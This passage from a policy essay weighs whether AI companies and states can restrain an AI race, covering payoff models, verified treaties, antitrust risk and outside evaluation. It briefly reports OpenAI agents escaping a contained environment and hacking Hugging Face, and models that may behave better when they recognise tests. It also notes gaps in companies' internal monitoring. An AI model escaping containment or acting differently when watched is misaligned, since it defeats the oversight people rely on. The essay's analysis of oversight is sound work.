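A state can change this by adding a penalty. If a regulator fines the cheat 20 in the period after discovery, then with T = 21 and d = 0.9, the required detection probability falls from 1 to 0.5. A state can also raise q by sending inspectors, or shut down the model so that the cheat keeps no lead. These measures require legal power that a professional network lacks.

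### If the companies fear the technology itself

The model assumes a company would rather race alone than have both companies hold back. This may be wrong if the company thinks a catastrophe would ruin it too. To see how the payoffs change, we can assign 0 to a company that holds back while its rival races, then subtract 3 from every outcome in which either company races. The 3 is the expected loss from a disaster that would hit both.

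| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | After subtracting the shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −3 |

Racing alone now brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. A company that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, even in secret. But if it expects the rival to race, it will race too, since −2 is better than −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what the companies expect of each other.

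Even a company that trusts its rival may race if it thinks the rival distrusts it, because a distrustful rival will race. The companies need common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other prefers joint restraint, knows that the other knows the same about it, and so on. Public commitments, shared tests and conversations between engineers at the two companies can help create this knowledge. In this game, a professional network might therefore succeed without state fines or inspectors.

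How much trust a company needs depends on the payoffs. Given the table's values, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If holding back alone would lose it 10 instead of 3, it would need to be about 89% sure. A larger prize raises the expected loss needed to change the game. That loss must exceed T−R, which is 2 in the table but would be 18 if T were 21. A decisive lead therefore makes assurance harder, unless the research that could produce it is also far more dangerous.

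Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to states that might race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race assume, rivals would have reason to attack the project before its completion. A loss of control would also endanger the country that built the system, and the few people in charge of it could overturn that country's democracy. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order.

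Fear does not always produce this ranking. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build the system despite the danger.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when fear would be enough for companies that care only about profit. In their model two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can go. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly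 the rate of disaster that the firms face if they race:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms cannot keep up a permanent slowdown.
- Between that level and (1−g)α, both racing and a safe pace are stable.
- Above (1−g)α, a safe pace is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, fear makes a slowdown possible but not certain. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour restraint.

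Two features of the model support the case for enforcement. First, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they have no reason to slow down for a danger that would hurt the public without destroying the industry. Second, if rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a product, the firm can build a lasting lead before then. Fudenberg and Koh find that over part of the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay before rivals see progress is short enough.

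At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and analyses how far trust can restrain the companies. In its model, trust is each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster. An endless race between rational firms becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Faster detection of a rival's decision can do harm at intermediate levels, because a firm that will soon learn of the decision is tempted to wait and let the rival stop first. Very fast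 detection removes this problem.

States may also find themselves in different games at different times. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. They vary the gap between two states, the winner's advantage, the perceived harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about how to build such a system. Rivals that are close together and expect little harm from a catastrophe will race. As the harm they expect increases, they may enter an assurance game, and eventually each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In a fourth case, the leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

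Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. This evidence makes an assurance game more plausible, but polls don't show what a government would do if it could win.

A company that was certain its rival had stopped and that nobody was watching would race in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back in an assurance game. This would be the cleanest test of which game companies are in, but nobody can arrange it, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Public statements are weak evidence because a company gains in either game when its rival slows down, which gives it reason to say that it would pause if others did. Martin's description of companies that want assurance before they slow down also fits both games.

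Behaviour that requires a sacrifice is better evidence. A company in an assurance game wants its rivals to see that it has stopped, so it should welcome outsiders who inspect its unreleased models. A company that plans to cheat would prefer a promise without inspection. It would also be evidence if a company with a comfortable lead slowed down to its own disadvantage, or if companies agreed to a pause but exempted the research most likely to put one of them ahead.

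### Who "we" are

If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, or cannot establish enough trust, somebody has to inspect them and punish violations. Proposals for AI governance are often vague about who would do this. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in Maas's book and objects that the word hides who holds power. Showing that "we" need global rules does not explain why the states and companies that could create them would do so.

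States can regulate markets, control the supply of chips and impose costs on firms, but the companies have the technical knowledge and make the decisions about each model. States have also been reluctant to use their powers. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, members of the United Nations committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. In talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but the next administration declined to enforce them, so a rule that depends on one government's support may last no longer than a company's promise.

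Chesterman gives further examples of his rule that major institutions follow crises. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the trenches of the First World War. Climate change shows that action is hard when a crisis unfolds slowly, even when scientists largely agree about the problem. AI moves fast, and he sees no such consensus about it.

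This pattern is a problem for supporters of enforcement, because if states act only after a disaster, nobody will enforce restraint while it could still prevent one. The examples also leave out crises that produced no institution, so they don't show that a disaster would be enough. A smaller shock may have some effect. Martin traces part of the alarm of September 2026 to an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Company leaders then called for a slowdown, but their calls gave nobody the power to impose one.

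### Treaties with verification

A single government could enforce limits on its own companies, but it too may fear falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri thinks the sacrifice is self-defeating because technological leads disappear quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But governments that hold this belief have the same reason to race as the companies they would regulate.

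This is why many advocates of enforcement want a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) add in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the supply chain for AI hardware is global and that harm from AI will cross borders. The forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. It would prefer that America pause AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

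*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A pact between just the two countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under the plan, the United States and China therefore lead a coalition that pressures every other state to join.

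The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval, and it would monitor them. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the scale of today's leading systems. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount. Groups of more than 16 high-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. The coalition would first sanction violators and could then disrupt their projects.

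The most controversial part is a ban on certain research. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. A limit on computation alone would become steadily less effective, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. They also acknowledge that America would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their surveillance powers.

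Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder scheme, in which developers could exceed a set amount of computation only under close oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if audits showed unacceptable risk. This would give institutes like those in NAAIMES a power they now lack. But no test can certify a model as safe. Some of the writers whom Scholefield and colleagues review want regulators to show that a model is dangerous before intervening, while others would make the developer prove that it is safe. Because today's tests are so weak, the choice of who must provide the proof could decide most cases.

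A treaty also has to detect cheating, though not every time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading state and one six months behind. The follower would need twelve months to overtake a leader that had stopped. In the main example, a 32% chance of detection within those twelve months is enough to deter it. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that cared mainly about preventing a breakout would want far more monitoring. A race also remains stable in this model even when cooperation is possible.

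Monitoring has to increase over time because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up. More monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but after about 19 months in the example, it costs more than the states gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The payoffs are assumptions, as Gan acknowledges, so these dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism applies more generally, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to pause for decades while chip production continues.

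States may also refuse inspection because of what it reveals. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman discuss this argument but expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, since its development would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. This is optimistic, because a laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers and to train its next model.

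### Leicht's doubt

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major power has an incentive to accept a preventive treaty that the others would also accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries on AI. The United States and China increasingly guard their leading models as strategic assets, so better verification technology doesn't make inspection politically acceptable. Smaller powers have little leverage, and a proposal from them may look like an attempt to catch up.

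Governments change their positions on AI faster than they negotiate agreements. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical measure on a marginal subject. Once AI became politically important, leaders reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the Act almost failed. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race had continued for four years after the First World War, despite its cost and many good arguments against it. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and America had little need for more ships. He therefore recommends preparing narrow agreements that leaders could adopt quickly after a shock, such as a cyberattack that threatened several states. His model is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, though he notes that it did not last.

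Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building, and they too want a text ready for when leaders decide to act. But they warn that delay makes enforcement harder, because chips spread and secret facilities become more likely. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, and a reactive agreement might come too late for that.

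Leicht's plan is more realistic if serious but limited accidents come first, and a detailed treaty drafted in advance may not fit the politics when it is needed. But waiting for incentives to change is fatal if people cannot recover from the first serious loss of control. Leicht's essay also predates the alarm of 2026, which changed what company leaders said within weeks. Leaders at a crisis summit would have little time to invent thresholds or tests, and would probably take them from whichever experts had some ready.

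## The case that expert networks lack the authority to decide

If leaders in a crisis adopted thresholds from whichever experts had them ready, those experts would in effect decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Some critics object to this even if the thresholds work well, and their objections need different remedies. They argue that members of the network think alike because they share funders and friends, and that companies gain when their own experts define safety. They also say that people who bear the risks, or lose the benefits of a delayed product, are not represented, and that rivals who agree to hold back may form a cartel.

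### Shared funders and friends

The 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes in detail what holds the AI safety community together. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. Some computer science professors used his grants to buy time off from teaching and did not ask what ideas he wanted to promote.

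The researchers examined forums, forecasts, prize competitions, career advice and research papers. They asked how these helped the community grow and settle what counts as knowledge, and concluded that each reinforced the others. A student might join a reading group, find career advice on a forum, take a job at an AI company and keep learning from papers other members post. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach public debate by several routes.

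Ahmed and colleagues did not study a comparison group in depth, so their evidence cannot show that the community is more uniform than others. They also looked at the places where the community builds itself, where agreement is probably easiest to see. Explaining how a belief spread does not establish whether it is true, and the presence of community members in government does not show that officials would have decided differently without them.

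*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, offers some evidence of disagreement among them. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and they could disagree about how AI will go wrong while sharing assumptions about which dangers deserve study.

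In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) answers the charge that the community is insular by arguing that its members come from many countries and disciplines and have different financial stakes in AI. That variety matters less if they depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. The evaluator METR employs several people who used to work at AI companies, and it has also hired people from the foundation and similar groups.

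Funding can narrow a field even if no donor asks for a particular result. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. If funders advertise mainly technical topics, researchers who would study people may never apply. A network formed this way might watch closely for the dangers its methods can detect and miss others.

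Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He called it "misguided" and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His criticism supports the charge that a few people steer the field, though it also shows a prominent member dissenting in public.

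In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct for safety research that would attack these problems directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out eight principles. Among other things, researchers would have to:

- register their hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, unless release would be dangerous
- name their funders and conflicts of interest, and any privileged access that an independent team would lack
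- commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim
- publish critics' reports alongside the paper
- keep a record of what they remain uncertain about.

Reviewers would score each principle as absent, partial or met in a paper. Researchers who withheld dangerous material would have to list it, justify withholding it, explain how others could gain access and say when they would reconsider.

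Navaie tested some related measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Such checks are also uncommon in mainstream AI research, so their absence isn't a sign that safety researchers are unusually prone to groupthink.

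Hostile review is the best of the proposed remedies for groupthink, provided that the reviewers come from outside the group. A rival team with the same donor might find every statistical error but share all of the original team's assumptions. Navaie's code also calls for audits by people from other disciplines, which would help more than review by such a team. Disclosure would at least let readers see the ties, but Ahmed has found forum users advising one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism.

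The code has no legal force, and researchers who adopt it on their own would spend time and money that their competitors save. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply it. The donors could answer their critics by making hostile review a condition of their grants.

### Companies that define safety

Company researchers work for firms that profit from AI. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on. A former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but its competitors have the same incentive.

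A company also gains if it can influence what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that people in the field tend to define safety more narrowly, by catastrophic risks from future systems. The narrower definition can let a company spend heavily on safety without addressing the harms its current products cause. But it can also hurt the company, because the risk of catastrophe is the strongest reason to stop its most ambitious research.

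*Getting democracy wrong* (2024) argues that the process behind the Asilomar AI Principles promoted longtermist beliefs, restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. The principles came out of a 2017 meeting of AI researchers and executives, held at the same conference grounds where biologists had met largely without the public in 1975. The separate principles of 2026 are open to a similar objection because they leave laboratories to assess their own models.

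Disclosure partly answers this charge. Under Navaie's code, a company's researchers would declare who paid them and report failures as well as successes, so readers could discount a reassuring paper. But readers would still not see a paper that company lawyers stopped before publication. Registering studies in advance would help, because outsiders would notice if a registered study never appeared, but a company could still prevent its staff from registering a study that might embarrass it. Researchers who leave for a nonprofit escape the company's reviewers, but often get their funding from the same few donors.

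### People without a seat

Even a network free of bias and commercial influence might have no right to decide for others. Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, told Hendrix that letting the people who build AI make all the decisions about regulating it was a danger to democracy. The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to work on AI safety, called the vision behind the race to human-level AI "a kind of tyranny". In Torres's view, the vision came almost entirely from white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, who now want to impose it on everyone. Ahmed thinks a "manufactured urgency" about speculative risks takes officials' time away from problems with testable solutions.

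These critics are concerned about social justice and current harms. Torres acknowledges that many employees of AI companies reject the utopian ideas or have never heard of them, so the ideas cannot explain everything the companies do. Burrell's point about democracy does not depend on anyone's motives.

Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, makes a similar complaint from the right in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a self-reinforcing system in which companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, and donors subsidise journalists who cover the danger. The resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. The group calls the evaluators "unelected intermediaries" and fears that whoever defines "safe" AI will gain influence over what AI systems tell people.

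Careers and funding ties do not show that an evaluator has judged a model on political grounds. Developers decide whether to admit evaluators such as METR, so these evaluators are not yet gatekeepers. They would come much closer to being gatekeepers if governments adopted proposals to make companies accept evaluators on their premises.

The group's examples include Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 outlined ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's reach without banning him. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for experiments in public participation. Burrell and Torres want the public to have more say over AI, but the Foundation distrusts an attempt to give the public that say because of who was involved. A consultation may therefore not earn much trust if the same network chooses the people who run it.

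One reply is to open up membership, and parts of the community are still hard to join. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Easier entry would bring in more dissenting researchers, but it would do little for a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover, or a worker who fears losing a job. Few such people have the time or training to take part. Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power with Burrell, pointed out that good methods of consulting communities work locally, while companies build general-purpose models for everybody, and he did not claim to have a solution.

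A more promising remedy is to let experts advise on the facts and have public bodies set the thresholds. Testers might estimate how much a model would raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. An elected legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, would then decide whether the model's medical benefits justify that risk. Within one country, this would answer much of the complaint about representation, though people elsewhere would bear some of the risk without a vote. Experts would still have considerable influence because they would choose what to measure.

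### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition (antitrust) law protects customers from rivals who agree not to compete. In the simple model of two companies, both earn more when both hold back than when both race. An outsider could not tell from their profits alone whether a pause was preventing a disaster or sparing them the cost of competing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, usually including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has this form, because rivals promise to stop developing and releasing products.

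Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

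Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about truly voluntary pauses. A contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

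Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed on a slowdown when they publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that the slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of an agreement because they express general support for a slower pace, with no trigger or date.

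Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who write as opponents of monopoly, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

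The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes leave them more room than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But official guidance is thin. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration and did not replace them, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about when it asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies took comments on possible new guidelines until 21 May 2026 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether existing law was enough (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

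Guidelines could specify when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason, but they would not stop private lawsuits. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This would largely remove the cartel problem and give elected representatives the final decision. Congress would still rely on experts to judge which capabilities the statute should cover and whether a model has them. Many of those experts have ties to the companies or to the same donors, so Congress would have good reason to require disclosure and hostile review as well.

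## Can outsiders and rivals see what AI companies are doing?

A law that makes developers stop at a threshold will achieve little if nobody outside the company can tell when a model has reached it. An informal pause has the same weakness, because rivals who cannot detect cheating (the probability q in the model of two companies) have little reason to trust one another. Outsiders have some ways of finding things out that a company can't prevent, such as satellite photography. Other ways depend on the company's permission or on an employee willing to take a risk.

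### Computing capacity

Data centres are the hardest thing for AI companies to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which produce heat, and the equipment that cools them is visible from above. Epoch AI, a research group, can estimate how much power a site can use without the company's consent, by combining satellite photographs with building permits, company announcements and other public records. That figure can be used to estimate the number of chips at the site, and then the number of operations they could perform.

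A rough calculation shows how much such an estimate can reveal. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so the site holds about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site takes just under ten hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A developer who spread the same run over a month would need less than 1.4% of the site, and nobody looking at photographs could tell it from a small rise in customer traffic.

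Satellite estimates are good evidence of whether a company has kept a promise to stop building data centres, but very poor evidence of whether it has kept a promise to stop training. They put a ceiling on what a company could do, but cannot show which tenant is using a shared building, or whether the chips are being used to serve customers or train the next model. The ceiling also becomes less informative as algorithms improve. Permits and company announcements are easier to obtain in some countries than in others.

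### Tests of models

Anyone with an account, including the developer's competitors, can test a model after its release. Before release, the developer decides how much time and information testers get.

In June 2026 METR published the results of its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 (METR 2026). Its staff gave the model 38 of their hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 succeeded on some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. It still misread some nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks alone could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because testers can find that limit only with tasks the model fails. METR therefore also relied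 on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

Better tasks would help, but testers have to write them faster than models learn to solve them. In November, METR staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Shared testing methods, such as those of NAAIMES, are little help in deciding when to stop if every leading model passes the hardest test available.

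### Reviews of companies' safety claims

A reviewer examines a company's whole argument that its models are safe, and the review can cover models that no outsider has used. In August 2026, Anthropic published such an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of 15 July, including one that it used only internally. Anthropic called this model "Model 2" and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders would have had no straightforward way to learn that it existed if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

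One chapter concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's main claims were these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed.
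4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. If one of these problems does exist, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic was less sure of this for unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does.

The company also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and so behave better during tests than elsewhere.

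On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses whether Anthropic was right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence and did not collect their own. Anthropic had the right to redact any passage or veto publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept every conclusion.

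The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

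An assurance based on limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited, and someone has to notice when that changes. In its June test, METR could not find the upper limit of the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covered. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models were not about to cause a catastrophe in July, but much weaker evidence that their successors will be safe.

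In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the claim, but only because of later evidence, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

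#### Access from the inside

Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. The company said evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in it and not depend on it for money. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic could still require some redactions.

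To estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computation, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's appeal for a slower pace.

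METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence about the speed of research in any frontier company, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For the October review, METR had seen one document and published everything it wanted to, but in November it had seen far more and could publish less of what had persuaded it.

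The width of METR's estimate also makes any agreement to slow down harder to verify. If a company slowed from 2 times the old rate of progress to 1.5, the new figure would still lie well inside METR's range, so evaluators could not confirm the slowdown from benchmark scores alone. They would need to see which experiments had stopped.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, so METR's doubt had no automatic effect.

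Other companies have given outsiders less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In October METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring by the company itself, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

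Even full access may not settle whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong when an evaluator has to judge a safety argument, but weaker for checking a pause, because someone with access to a company's computing records could probably tell whether it was running a particular training job.

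### What companies tell one another

Rival AI companies can share information through their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities in models (including ways to get round their safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum developed the rules over about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

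In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of techniques for defeating safeguards, and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used this information to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The exchanges are confidential, partly to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of how much members share.

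Most of these examples concern users attacking a model. Warning other companies about such attacks does the sender little harm and helps every recipient. The companies similarly benefit from sharing information about competitors who copy their models. A company has much less reason to tell rivals that its unreleased model has acquired a valuable new ability. The agreement allows warnings about worrying capabilities, but it gives no member the right to inspect another's laboratory or check that it has stopped a project.

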